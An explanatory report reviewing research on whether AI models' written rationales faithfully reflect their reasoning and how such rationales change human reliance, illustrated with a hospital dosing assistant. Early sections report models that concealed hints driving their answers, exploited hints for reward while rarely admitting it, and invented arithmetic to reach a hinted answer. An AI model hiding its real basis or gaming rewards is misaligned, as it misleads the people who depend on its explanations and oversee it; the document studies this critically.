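Researchers can run the basic test of faithfulness without looking inside the model. They ask a question and record the answer, then ask it again with an irrelevant addition, such as a note that a professor favours option C. If the answer switches to C, the note very probably caused the switch, and a faithful rationale would mention the note.

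Miles Turpin and colleagues made this kind of test well known in 2023. In one version, they reordered the options in a prompt so that the correct one always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that letter even when it was wrong, and wrote detailed arguments for it. Barez and colleagues report that accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks and that the explanations never mentioned the pattern.

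Developers have since trained "reasoning models" to write a long chain of thought before they answer. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested two of them with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Young (2026), reviewing the study in *Lie to Me*, notes that the chains that concealed a hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so length doesn't show that a rationale is complete. When further training had taught models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

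Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models that anyone can download, using 498 multiple-choice questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Another AI model, acting as judge, found that the model acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The models acknowledged 79.4% of the hints presented as coming from a stolen answer key, but only 35.5% of those presented as the model's own answer from an earlier conversation.

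These newer figures look much better than Anthropic's, but the two sets aren't directly comparable. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly double its earlier result. Young suggests the increase may reflect more explicit hints, changes to the model, and a judge that accepted a broader range of statements as acknowledgement. Scoring the same 10,276 cases another way raised the overall figure from 69.7% to 82.6%, so a few points' difference on such a test isn't a good reason for a hospital to choose one assistant over another.

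Young's most useful comparison for someone receiving advice is between the model's reasoning and its final answer, because they may read only the answer. A keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only about 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Keyword counts are crude, but they seem unlikely to produce such a large gap on their own. The doctor on the ward could be reading an explanation about kidneys while the hidden reasoning repeatedly mentions the patient's age.

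In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object to the whole approach. They argue that a rationale that omits the hint may be incomplete rather than false, since no short text could cover everything that happens in a network. To test whether such rationales still influenced the answers, they replaced each one with three dots, which changed more than 20% of the answers in many of their settings. They also sampled many responses to the same question. When the hint came from a professor, the chance that at least one of 16 responses would mention it rose to nearly 90% for one small model but stayed below 50% for two others. For hints in the formatting or metadata, extra samples made little difference.

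This fairly corrects the claim that every such rationale is invented, but it doesn't help the doctor much, because the doctor sees one response, not sixteen. If the patient's age settled the dose and the kidney result played a small part, a rationale that mentions only the kidneys leaves out the factor the doctor most needs to know about.

Written reasoning also seems to affect a model's answer more on some tasks than on others. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that the reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer. It also cites 2026 research on "performative" reasoning, which continues long after the model has settled on an answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) links the difference to task difficulty, and tests this by inserting errors into the reasoning to see whether they affect what follows. If that is right, a rationale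 for a routine dose is less likely to have affected the model's answer than one for a difficult case.

### Can the rationale predict the next answer?

Planted hints will tell researchers less and less as models stop falling for them. Mayne and colleagues instead measure whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. The observer sees, for example, a model's verdict on one heart patient and guesses its verdict on another who differs in one or two respects. The observer guesses once without the model's explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

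(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the explanation has removed 6 of the 20 points of error, which gives a score of 0.3.

All 18 models in the study, including GPT-5.2 and versions of Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, wrote explanations that helped, with scores from 0.11 to 0.37. A model's own explanations also helped more than other models' explanations of the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This is good evidence that the explanations contain information about how the model decides.

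However, between 5% and 15% of them led every observer to the wrong guess. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should carry on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to carry on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

The observers in this study were language models, so it is unclear whether the explanations would help a doctor as much. Even if they did, the doctor would have learned only to predict the assistant.

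A hospital can run a simple version of these tests itself. It can enter the kidney patient again as a 44-year-old, then as an 84-year-old with healthy kidneys, and see which change alters the recommendation. If only the age makes a difference, the sentence about the kidneys is unfaithful. A pharmacist still has to check whether the sentence is true, because testing the assistant can't settle that.

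### Faithful or not, true or not

The two checks can come out in four combinations.

| | True of the world | False of the world |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | The assistant used the kidney result, and its rationale cites it. The reader can learn about both the drug and the assistant, unless the rationale stops at a bare rule, as MYCIN's did. | The assistant halves all doses after 80, and its rationale states that everyone over 80 needs half. A reader who checks will discover a fault in the assistant. One who doesn't will learn a bad rule. |
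| **Unfaithful** | The assistant went by age, but its rationale correctly describes how the kidneys clear the drug. The reader can learn pharmacology, and will get the wrong idea of the assistant. | The assistant went by age, and its rationale gives a mistaken account of the drug. The reader gets the wrong idea of both, even if the dose is right. |

Claude's description of carrying the one belongs in the lower left cell. Barez and colleagues also describe a model whose rationale belongs in the lower right. The model's prompt contained a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4, and the model made up arithmetic that gave 4.

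A trainee who wants to learn pharmacology needs a rationale from the left-hand column, and may not mind which row it comes from. The row matters to the hospital, because a doctor who has read several true but unfaithful rationales about kidneys will naturally assume that the assistant takes kidney function into account. If the next patient is 40 years old with failing kidneys, the assistant, which goes by age, will recommend the full dose. The doctor has learned enough pharmacology to catch the error, but the rationales have also given the doctor a reason not to look for it.

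False explanations can be useful too. Clancey reports that medical students long learned to think of bacteria "eating glucose", which helped them remember that low glucose in the fluid around the brain and spine is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Biological research has discredited this explanation, but it still works as a memory aid. A student who uses it will read that test correctly but may go wrong on any question that depends on where the glucose actually goes.

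### Correct advice with incorrect explanations

In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) tested what happens to people who receive good advice supported by bad reasons. They asked 160 people in the United States to classify photographs of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. Participants first read a description of the three styles and classified six photographs alone. They then classified twelve more in four groups of 40, each with a different kind of help. Finally, they classified six new photographs alone and described each style in their own words.

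GPT-4o supplied the advice and the explanations, and the researchers made sure the advice was always right. The incorrect explanations pointed to things visible in the photograph but described them as features of the wrong style. People could reopen the original descriptions of the styles at any time while working through the twelve photographs.

| Help with the twelve photographs | Correct with help | Correct afterwards, alone | Change since the first test | Score for describing the styles |
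|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% | −2.9 points | 57.2% |
| Advice only | 87.9% | 65.4% | +13.8 points | 62.4% |
| Advice and correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% | +13.7 points | 60.0% |
| Advice and incorrect explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% | +11.2 points | 54.6% |

In their abstract, Spitzer and colleagues report a "misinformation effect" that damaged people's ability to do the task, but their results support a weaker claim. In the final test, people who had read incorrect explanations scored about nine points below those who had read correct ones, which is roughly half a photograph out of six. That difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.085 after correction), and Spitzer and colleagues say in their results that the data don't support their hypothesis about it. They also emphasise how far accuracy fell in the incorrect-explanation group once the AI was gone. But it fell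 almost as far among people who had seen only the AI's advice, and some fall was inevitable because everyone had just lost advice that was always correct.

The harm is clearer in the written descriptions, which a language model scored in good agreement with two human coders. People who had read incorrect explanations had the lowest average score, below those who had received no help, but only the gap between them and the advice-only group was significant (p = 0.046 after correction). Reading a false reason seems to have left people less able to explain what distinguishes the styles than seeing the advice alone, although they could still recognise the buildings about as well as the advice-only group.

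Correct explanations didn't help much either. People who read them improved by 13.7 points between the first test and the last, compared with 13.8 for people who saw only the advice. Their higher final score in the table mostly reflects a higher score on the first test.

The session took about 15 minutes, and each person saw either all correct or all incorrect explanations, whereas a real assistant would mix them. Longer exposure might do more harm, or give people time to notice that something was wrong. A hospital that checked only its assistant's recommendations would have missed the problem in this experiment, because all the recommendations were right. So the pharmacist has to review a sample of the rationales as well as the doses.

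## Measure what a rationale does to reliance

Once the pharmacist has removed the false rationales, the hospital can test how the remaining ones change what doctors do. It has to count the doctors' decisions, because a questionnaire about trust won't be enough. *Is That Clear?* (2026), a study of clarifying questions in conversations with language models, cites earlier work in which features of the task changed how much people relied on an AI without changing how much they said they trusted it.

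### Record a first answer, then count the switches

Each doctor reads a case and writes down a dose without help. The doctor then sees the assistant's recommendation, with its rationale in a random half of the cases, and gives a final answer. Cases from past patients work best because a panel of pharmacists can settle the right doses beforehand and nobody is harmed when the assistant is wrong.

The hospital can set aside the cases where doctor and assistant agreed from the start, since the doctor had no different answer to switch to. It then groups the disagreements by whether the assistant was right, and calculates how often doctors switched to the assistant's answer in each group. Doing this with and without the rationale gives four percentages.

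Suppose the only possible answers are the full dose and half the dose, so that whenever the doctor and the assistant disagree, one of them is right. Without a rationale, doctors switch to the assistant's answer 60% of the time when it is right and 30% of the time when it is wrong. With a rationale, the figures rise to 75% and 45%. The number of correct final answers depends on how often the assistant is right when it and the doctor disagree.

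| Correct answers in 100 disagreements | Assistant right in 70 | Assistant right in 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Without the rationale | 42 by switching + 21 by refusing = 63 | 24 + 42 = 66 |
| With the rationale | 52.5 + 16.5 = 69 | 30 + 33 = 63 |

In each column, the rationale adds 15 points to both switching rates. This helps when the assistant is right in more than half of the disagreements and hurts when the assistant is right in fewer, so the rationale looks like a success in the first column and does harm in the second.

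When the doctors see a rationale, they are readier to switch but no better at telling good advice from bad. With or without one, they switch to right advice 30 percentage points more often than to wrong advice. Psychologists have a finer measure called d′ ("d-prime"), which converts each rate into a position on a bell curve and subtracts one from the other. Here it goes from 0.78 to 0.80, which is practically no change.

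An assistant's accuracy in disagreements can differ a lot from its overall accuracy. If an assistant is right 85% of the time, a junior doctor is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, then only the assistant is right in 25.5% of cases (0.85 × 0.30) and only the doctor is right in 10.5% (0.15 × 0.70). The assistant is right in 71% of their disagreements. With a senior doctor who is right 90% of the time, that falls to 39%. These two percentages nearly match the two columns of the table, so the same rationale from the same assistant could raise the junior's score and lower the senior's.

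Real cases usually have more than two possible answers, so a doctor who rejects a wrong dose may choose another wrong one. Some researchers therefore count recovery, which means rejecting the AI's wrong answer and finding the right one. Others don't ask people for their own answer before showing them the AI's, and record only how often people end up agreeing with the AI. This is easier, but it also counts people who would have given the same answer without the AI.

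Measuring the second switching rate also takes a lot of wrong advice. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 45% at the usual 5% significance level, a hospital needs about 160 disagreements over wrong advice with the rationale and another 160 without it. It needs more if the same few doctors supply them all. A good assistant makes few mistakes, so a hospital that waits for them to occur will collect very little data on wrong advice, even if it collects plenty on right advice.

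### More compliance without better decisions

The suspicion that explanations mainly persuade predates today's language models. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, cites a 2021 study from the University of Washington and Microsoft, which found that explanations could make people more likely to accept an answer whether or not it was correct.

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) tested this on real work. MIT Solve runs contests for projects with a social purpose, and its screeners decide which entries advance to the next round. In the experiment, 228 screeners made 3,002 decisions about 48 entries. They worked without AI, with only an AI recommendation, or with a recommendation and a written rationale.

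Screeners who had AI advice were 19% more likely to side with its recommendations, especially recommendations to reject. They made better decisions than screeners without advice, whether or not the advice included a rationale. Adding a rationale increased compliance further but didn't improve decisions more than the recommendation alone did.

An earlier account of the experiment, *The Narrative AI Advantage?* by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, reports that the extra compliance was on subjective criteria. GPT-4, which gave the advice, could fail an entry on objective criteria, which are matters of fact, or on subjective criteria, which call for an opinion. Screeners followed its advice on subjective criteria 12 percentage points more often when it came with a rationale, but the rationale made no significant difference on objective criteria.

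*AI explanations may do more harm than good*, a trade-press report (Wright, 2026), describes further findings from the newest version of the paper. Rationales led screeners to reject more entries that an independent expert panel thought should have advanced. They also reduced what the paper calls "productive overrides", in which a screener spots a bad recommendation and refuses it.

This evidence is strong in that the entries and the screeners were real. But the study judged correctness by a panel's opinion of young projects, and a screener who disagreed with the panel may occasionally have been right. The organisation would struggle to notice the harm. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) points out that screening failures are invisible because rejected ideas are rarely pursued far enough to show that rejecting them was a mistake.

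Marusich and colleagues varied how persuasive their explanations were. Some participants saw only the prediction, while others also saw a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. The researchers expected more persuasive text to increase reliance and reduce accuracy. The explanations made people follow both right and wrong predictions more often, but made no substantial difference to accuracy. Average accuracy can hide the pattern in the worked example, because gains on right advice can cancel losses on wrong advice.

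### Gains and losses from the same explanation

Both effects appear in a study of skin photographs. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 people without medical training to judge whether a mark on the skin was a harmless mole or melanoma, a dangerous cancer. Zewe (2026) reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that *Nature Medicine* published the work in August 2026. Each person judged 12 photographs with and without AI help. The researchers chose the photographs so that the AI was right about ten and wrong about two.

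Everyone who got help saw the AI's verdict and its confidence. Some also saw a heat map, similar photographs with the same diagnosis, or an explanation written by the language model GPT-4V. Average accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8% with help, but this average combines two very different results.

| Help with the photograph | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong |
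|---|---|---|
| Verdict and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The formats that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong. Compared with the verdict alone, the written explanation gained 4.8 points on photographs the AI got right and lost 6.5 on those it got wrong. Ten of the AI's twelve verdicts were right, so the net benefit was 4.8 × 10/12 − 6.5 × 2/12, or about 2.9 points. If people reacted the same way to a less accurate AI, the explanation would break even at about 58% accuracy and lose nearly a point at 50%.

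The extra loss from written explanations, compared with the verdict alone, was statistically significant (p = 0.035), but the differences between formats in overall accuracy were not. GPT-4V is also several generations old, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt may have encouraged a confident tone.

Three dermatologists rated the explanations for correctness and usefulness. When the AI was right, participants benefited more from a written explanation than from a heat map or similar photographs, and this advantage was clearest when the explanation was poor. In one case, the AI mistook an unusual mole for melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote that "the shape of one half does not match the other half." That is a warning sign of melanoma, and the mole was somewhat irregular. A dermatologist would know how much irregularity is too much, but a lay reader can only see that the picture roughly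 fits the description.

Some studies combine people's responses to right and wrong advice into one score for appropriate reliance, which can make greater compliance look like better judgement. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested advice from an AI that used several kinds of input, and found that explanations raised this combined score. When the advice was right, people followed it 74.6% of the time with an explanation and 69.9% without one. When it was wrong, they overrode it 37.7% of the time with an explanation and 40.0% without one, a difference well within chance. The paper rightly warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

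### A withdrawn claim about puzzles

*The Persuasion Paradox* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used a procedure close to the one described above. It gave 27 students up to 16 visual puzzles, each a three-by-three grid of shapes with one missing. The students chose an answer, saw the AI's answer, and then saw either an explanation written by a language model or a heat map. They could change their answer after seeing the AI's, and again after seeing the explanation or heat map.

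In 206 trials, the student's first answer differed from the AI's. When the AI was right, students had the correct answer 64.8% of the time after seeing its answer and 62.0% after also seeing its explanation. When it was wrong, they were correct 33.7% of the time at both points. The explanation barely affected their answers, though it raised their average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5. It may have come too late to do more, because the students had already decided whether to accept the AI's answer.

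A second experiment had 100 other students in five groups of 20. One group had no AI, one saw only the AI's answer, and the other three saw its answer with either a written explanation, a heat map or the model's probabilities for each option. The AI was right on six of the ten puzzles. Students who read written explanations recovered from 16.2% of its errors, compared with 37.5% for those who saw probabilities. The first version of the paper concluded that explanations "substantially suppress" people's ability to recover from the AI's mistakes.

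The August 2026 revision, now called *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, withdrew that claim. It reports no statistically significant differences in recovery, and no significant improvement in accuracy from explanations, heat maps or probabilities over the AI's answer alone. Each group had 20 students and four wrong answers, which gave it only 80 chances to recover, about half the number in the earlier estimate. The first version also reported the same test statistic for recovery as for accuracy, which suggests that recovery may never have been tested separately.

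In the revision, Cohen and colleagues also play down the best result from the first version, an accuracy of 69.5%. It came from a rule that accepted the AI's answer when its top choice was well ahead of its second, and otherwise kept the student's answer. They had not tested the rule on new participants, only applied it afterwards to answers from the group that saw probabilities, and they now treat it only as a benchmark.

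This experiment was too small to establish the difference in recovery, 16% against 37%, but the difference would matter a great deal if a larger experiment confirmed it. The withdrawal therefore doesn't show that explanations are harmless in such puzzles.

### Explanations that improved both rates

The third experiment in the same paper gave the opposite result. Cohen and colleagues gave 80 students ten questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, which asks people to analyse short written arguments. The AI again got six right and four wrong.

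| Shown with the AI's answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Recovered when it was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by LSAT experts | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Students who read the language model's explanations followed more of its right answers and also corrected more of its wrong ones. Greater willingness to follow the AI can't explain both changes, because it would have led students to correct fewer wrong answers. They still failed to correct over half of the errors, and there were only 20 of them, so the exact figures could easily change in a repeat. But a hospital should hope for this kind of result from its own test.

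Explanations can also help when they are chosen according to how much a person trusts the AI. Srinivasan (2025) tested this with lay people answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses. Participants saw an explanation supporting the AI's answer when their trust was low and a counter-explanation when it was high. This reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38% and improved decision accuracy by up to 20%. The method requires a reasonable estimate of each person's trust and a system that can generate arguments against its own advice, so it offers little support for attaching one favourable rationale to every recommendation.

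Evidence that people can check seems to affect reliance differently from argument. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) compared the effects of explanations and sources in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. *Is That Clear?* summarises their results as showing that explanations could increase reliance, while sources could help people reject more of the wrong answers. Readers can check an answer against its source, which may reveal that the answer is wrong.

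Examples have also done well in some tests. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes two experiments by Chen and colleagues, one with tables of data and one with text. People saw either the features that most influenced the AI or similar cases with known answers. Only the examples improved overall performance in either experiment. With the tables, people who saw the features did worse than people without AI help. Yet in the dermatology experiment, similar photographs increased both the gains and the losses. All of those photographs had the diagnosis the AI had already chosen, so they could support that diagnosis whether it was right or wrong.

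### The cost of checking

The main account of these differences comes from maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), who argued that people weigh the effort of checking advice against what they expect to gain from it. In their view, people who follow wrong advice aren't necessarily careless or too trusting, and an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking easy enough to be worthwhile.

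In the experiments, 731 people worked with a simulated AI to find the exit of a maze. The AI named an exit, and for some people it also drew a path. Checking a path is much easier than finding one, because a path to the wrong exit has to cross a wall. Drawing the path reduced overreliance in hard mazes but made little difference in easy ones, because people could quickly solve those themselves. Overreliance rose when the explanation was harder to follow, and fell when people could earn more for a correct answer.

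The same reasoning applies on the ward. Suppose the assistant is wrong in one of every ten cases, and checking catches four out of five errors. A doctor then has to check about 12 cases to catch one error. If each check takes half a minute, catching an error takes about six minutes, which most doctors would think worthwhile. If each check takes five minutes, it takes about an hour, and a tired doctor on a busy night will probably stop checking.

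In 2023, Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argued more broadly that an explanation helps someone make a decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. Being easy to understand or true to the AI's reasoning isn't enough. Most explanations in earlier experiments hadn't allowed this verification, which would account for the many disappointing results. Fok and Weld also thought that most decisions are hard to verify with any kind of explanation. A melanoma diagnosis, for example, can't be checked by following a drawn path, as the solution to a maze can.

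They also distinguished two ways of judging reliance. One is by outcome, as in counting switches, where every switch to a wrong answer is a mistake. The other is by strategy, which means judging whether following the AI was sensible given what the person could know at the time. If a doctor can't check the advice, and the assistant is right in 80% of their disagreements, the doctor does well to follow it every time. The hospital needs the outcomes to see how its rationales affect reliance, but it shouldn't blame this doctor for the 20% of disagreements in which the assistant was wrong.

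Differences in the effort needed to check a rationale fit many of the later results. An LSAT explanation uses the same words as the argument on the page, so a reader can compare them line by line. An explanation of a visual puzzle describes shapes in words, which the reader must turn back into shapes. Cohen and colleagues suggest this difference as one reason their two experiments had opposite results, but the experiments also differed in their models, the quality of their explanations and the usefulness of their probabilities. At MIT Solve, the rationale increased compliance only where the screeners had no fact to look up. Lane and colleagues report that screeners who clicked more on the AI's objective reasons for rejecting an entry were also more likely to override the AI, particularly when they had a rationale. Clicking may have led them to find errors, or people who already doubted the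 advice may have clicked more.

However, people in the dermatology experiment followed wrong advice more often with a rationale than without one. The difficulty of checking can't fully explain this, because people who simply ignored a rationale that was too hard to check would follow wrong advice about as often as they would without one. The rationale must have been persuasive in itself.

People may treat reading the rationale as a check. A study of hospital shift planning, *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), tracked users' eyes while they considered an AI's suggestions. When explanations were available, users looked more at them and less at the shift plan they were supposed to be judging. Their rate of acceptance didn't change significantly, and three participants missed the explanations entirely, so the study doesn't show that this led to worse plans. But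 the same change in attention could mean that a doctor spends longer on a case and less of that time on the patient's results. The latest version of the MIT Solve paper, as quoted by Wright, similarly describes rationales as "substituting persuasive text for independent verification".

Xu and colleagues suggest that a rationale may also change what people see. Someone who has just read that a mole has an irregular border will look for irregularities, and most moles have a few. On the ward, a sentence about slow kidneys might make a borderline blood result look worse than it is. The doctor would then check quickly and still reach the wrong answer.

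### Does expertise protect people?

People who know a subject can check a rationale more easily, so they ought to be harder to mislead. The dermatology study appears to confirm this. Alongside the lay participants, it tested 153 primary care physicians, who named up to three possible diseases for each of 12 photographs. With the AI's help, the accuracy of their first choice rose by 21.5 points, and wrong advice had almost no effect on it. Zewe reports that clinicians caught the AI's errors, and quotes the lead author, Orson Xu, as saying that "the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner."

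But without the AI, the physicians' first choice was correct in only 11.5% of cases. Their accuracy therefore couldn't have fallen by 21 points, as lay people's did when they read an explanation of a wrong verdict. A physician who abandoned one wrong diagnosis for the AI's wrong diagnosis would score zero both times, so accuracy alone wouldn't show the switch.

The study's measure of deference has a similar weakness. It classifies people as deferential if they never gave a correct answer when the AI was wrong. That works fairly well for the lay task, where someone who ignored the AI would usually get at least one of the two difficult photographs right. On the physicians' task, the AI was wrong in about two or three cases per person. Unaided accuracy was 11.5%, so roughly three-quarters of physicians who ignored the AI would still get all of those cases wrong and be labeled deferential.

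Xu and colleagues also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, to see whether the difference came from the people or the task. More of the students than the physicians were deferential. This is better evidence than the comparison with lay people, but people who know less dermatology will more often fail when the AI is wrong, even if they don't follow its advice. Each group's switching rates would show whether the students followed the AI more.

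The evidence is firmer that physicians gained little from the written explanations. Their accuracy rose by 25.8 points when they saw only the AI's verdict and confidence, and by 17.7 points when they also read an explanation. That difference wasn't significant, so although the explanations didn't visibly help, we can't conclude that they hurt. They did seem to help physicians judge their own answers. The correlation between physicians' confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with written explanations and 0.08 without any AI.

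The physicians' resistance also depended on whether they saw the AI's suggestion before making their own judgement. When they saw it first, the proportion classed as deferential was 19 points higher among those who read written explanations, a larger increase than with any other format. Although the measure is flawed, this result is a reason not to assume that a medical degree makes someone immune.

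At MIT Solve, the 72 experts and the 156 community screeners responded to rationales in much the same way. Lane and colleagues counted people as experts if they were employees, sponsors or reviewers of the organisation, so many of them may have known the contest better than they knew global health. The rationales also had the most influence on matters of opinion, where even a specialist in global health would have had little to check them against.

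Experts may just be more confident. In the puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues, students adopted the AI's answer in 81.8% of disagreements when they were least confident in their own, and in 35.9% when they were most confident. Rejecting advice out of confidence helps only if the confidence is justified. A consultant who ignores the assistant whenever it disagrees will score perfectly when the advice is wrong and terribly when it is right, even without reading any rationales.

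Knowledge probably helps a reader most when it bears on the particular reason given. The kidney specialist can see within seconds that a sentence about slow clearance doesn't fit a drug that leaves through the liver, while an excellent surgeon might accept it. The hospital should therefore report switching rates separately for juniors, seniors and specialists. For each group, it should choose wrong recommendations on cases that the group can usually solve unaided, so that doctors who switch will usually be giving up a correct answer.

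## Test understanding with the AI taken away

Switching rates don't show what doctors could work out without the assistant, because they are measured while its answer is on the screen. Testing that takes new cases and some of the doctors' time, so hospitals and researchers often use quicker measures, which can mislead. They ask people whether they understand, or ask them to predict what the AI will say.

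### Asking people whether they understand

Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people seven charts meant to explain an AI's predictions, such as a LIME chart for heart-attack risk and a heat map of a circuit board. Everyone saw each chart twice, once without and once with a written explanation by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. Each time, they rated the statement "I understand how the model works" from 1 to 5. The average was 3.61 without the written explanation and 3.96 with it. Trust in the predictions also rose, from 3.76 to 4.01.

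The study didn't test anyone's understanding. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that their results are consistent with the text giving people either a better grasp of the charts or only the illusion of one. Some of the text had little to do with how the model worked. The explanation of the circuit-board heat map ended by reporting that such maps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%, which is a reason to trust the heat map but doesn't help anyone read it.

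People overrate their understanding even when no AI is involved. Psychologists call it the illusion of explanatory depth when people think they can explain something in more depth than they can. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil demonstrated it by asking people to rate how well they understood 48 items, such as zips and can openers. The participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the items worked, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's account. They rated their understanding lower after writing the explanations than before. Participants overestimated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. Later studies found the illusion in experts too.

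An assistant on the ward could make this worse. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may feel they know whatever they can easily get from a search engine or an AI. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites some evidence that AI explanations also create an illusion of understanding. Participants in work by Chromik and colleagues felt they understood an AI's behaviour after reading its explanations, but did poorly at predicting its decisions in new cases.

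If the hospital still wants a rating, it should ask for it after the doctor has written out why slow kidneys call for a smaller dose. But the written explanation is better evidence than the rating.

### Asking people to predict the AI

People's predictions can at least be wrong. Researchers call prediction a proxy task, an artificial task that stands in for the one they care about. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether it is a good substitute.

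They used 24 photographs of plates of food and a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of each plate. The AI was right 75% of the time. It explained its judgements either by showing four similar plates or by listing the ingredients it had recognised. In the proxy task, 183 people saw the true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. In a second experiment, 102 other people judged the fat content themselves, and 65 of them saw both the AI's recommendation and its explanations.

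On the proxy task, which tested prediction, people scored 64% with either kind of explanation. On the real task, the kind of explanation made a difference when the AI was wrong. People who saw similar plates still answered correctly 63% of the time, compared with 48% for those who saw lists of ingredients. A developer who tested only prediction would have concluded that the choice of explanation didn't matter.

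People's preferences would also have misled the developer. In the proxy task, 62% preferred the similar plates, but in the real task, 63% preferred the lists of ingredients, which left them worse at catching errors. Explanations also raised people's ratings of their own understanding in the real task, from 3.67 to 3.84 out of 5, but the ratings didn't differ noticeably between the two kinds of explanation.

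Buçinca and colleagues think the two tasks differ because predicting an AI's answer from its explanation requires studying the explanation, whereas someone making a decision can ignore it. They also watched 11 people do the real task while thinking aloud, and these people's preferences looked more like those from the proxy task, perhaps because talking made them pay more attention. A hospital that asks doctors to talk through their decisions may therefore see more careful reasoning than usual.

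Besides, a trainee could learn to predict the assistant perfectly without knowing anything about kidneys.

### How to build the test

A sound test has three stages. The doctor first works out some doses alone, which shows what they already know. They then work through other cases with the assistant. Finally, the hospital switches the assistant off and gives the doctor new cases whose answers depend on the same reason.

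Scores from the middle stage can't replace scores from the last one. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) used people's speed at solving logic puzzles while help was available to try to predict their speed when working alone. The predictions were too high for people who had asked for help and too low for people who hadn't.

For the last stage, *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) argues for tasks that nobody can answer correctly without applying the rule in question. A drug cleared mostly by the liver makes a suitable new case, because a doctor who has learned only to halve the dose for poor kidney function will get it wrong.

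The correct answers on the test also have to vary. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) reanalyses an experiment by Cabitza and Vicente in which 289 medical students diagnosed simulated cases, first with different kinds of AI support and later alone. Thirty of the later cases depended on a hidden criterion, and the correct answer to all thirty was "positive". A student who habitually answered "positive" would have scored as well on them as one who had found the criterion.

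The hospital also needs a comparison group, because people improve with practice. In the puzzle study, participants who never asked for help improved from 2.03 to 3.86 correctly placed objects per minute. But according to *Verification Learning Theory*, Rani and colleagues found that people's unaided accuracy in judging claims fell over a month in which they also discussed claims with an AI. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much the AI contributed to such a change.

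Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, measured learning with a score called normalised change. If the second score is higher than the first, it is the share of the possible improvement that the person achieved:

(after − before) ÷ (1 − before)

A trainee who gets 0.50 of the cases right before and 0.65 after has a normalised change of 0.15 ÷ 0.50 = 0.30. Going from 0.80 to 0.86 also gives 0.30, because the gain of 0.06 is divided by the 0.20 the trainee had left to improve. If the score falls, the change is divided by the first score instead, so going from 0.50 to 0.40 gives −0.10 ÷ 0.50 = −0.20. An unchanged score gives zero.

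This measure can be above zero even when nobody has learned anything. Suppose a person has a 70% chance of getting any question right, and answers two questions before and two after. Luck alone will produce an average normalised change of about 0.08, because the formula counts some lucky rises more heavily than unlucky falls. Differences between groups are therefore more informative than any single group's score.

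### Three experiments about meals

Gajos and Mamykina tested whether people learn anything incidentally when they use an AI's advice. They showed people pictures and descriptions of two meals and asked which had more fat, protein, carbohydrate or fibre. Each question depended on one fact about nutrition, such as that avocados are a significant source of fat. There were three questions on each of eight facts, all mixed together. The first question on a fact was the pre-test, the second came with some kind of help, and the third tested what the person had learned.

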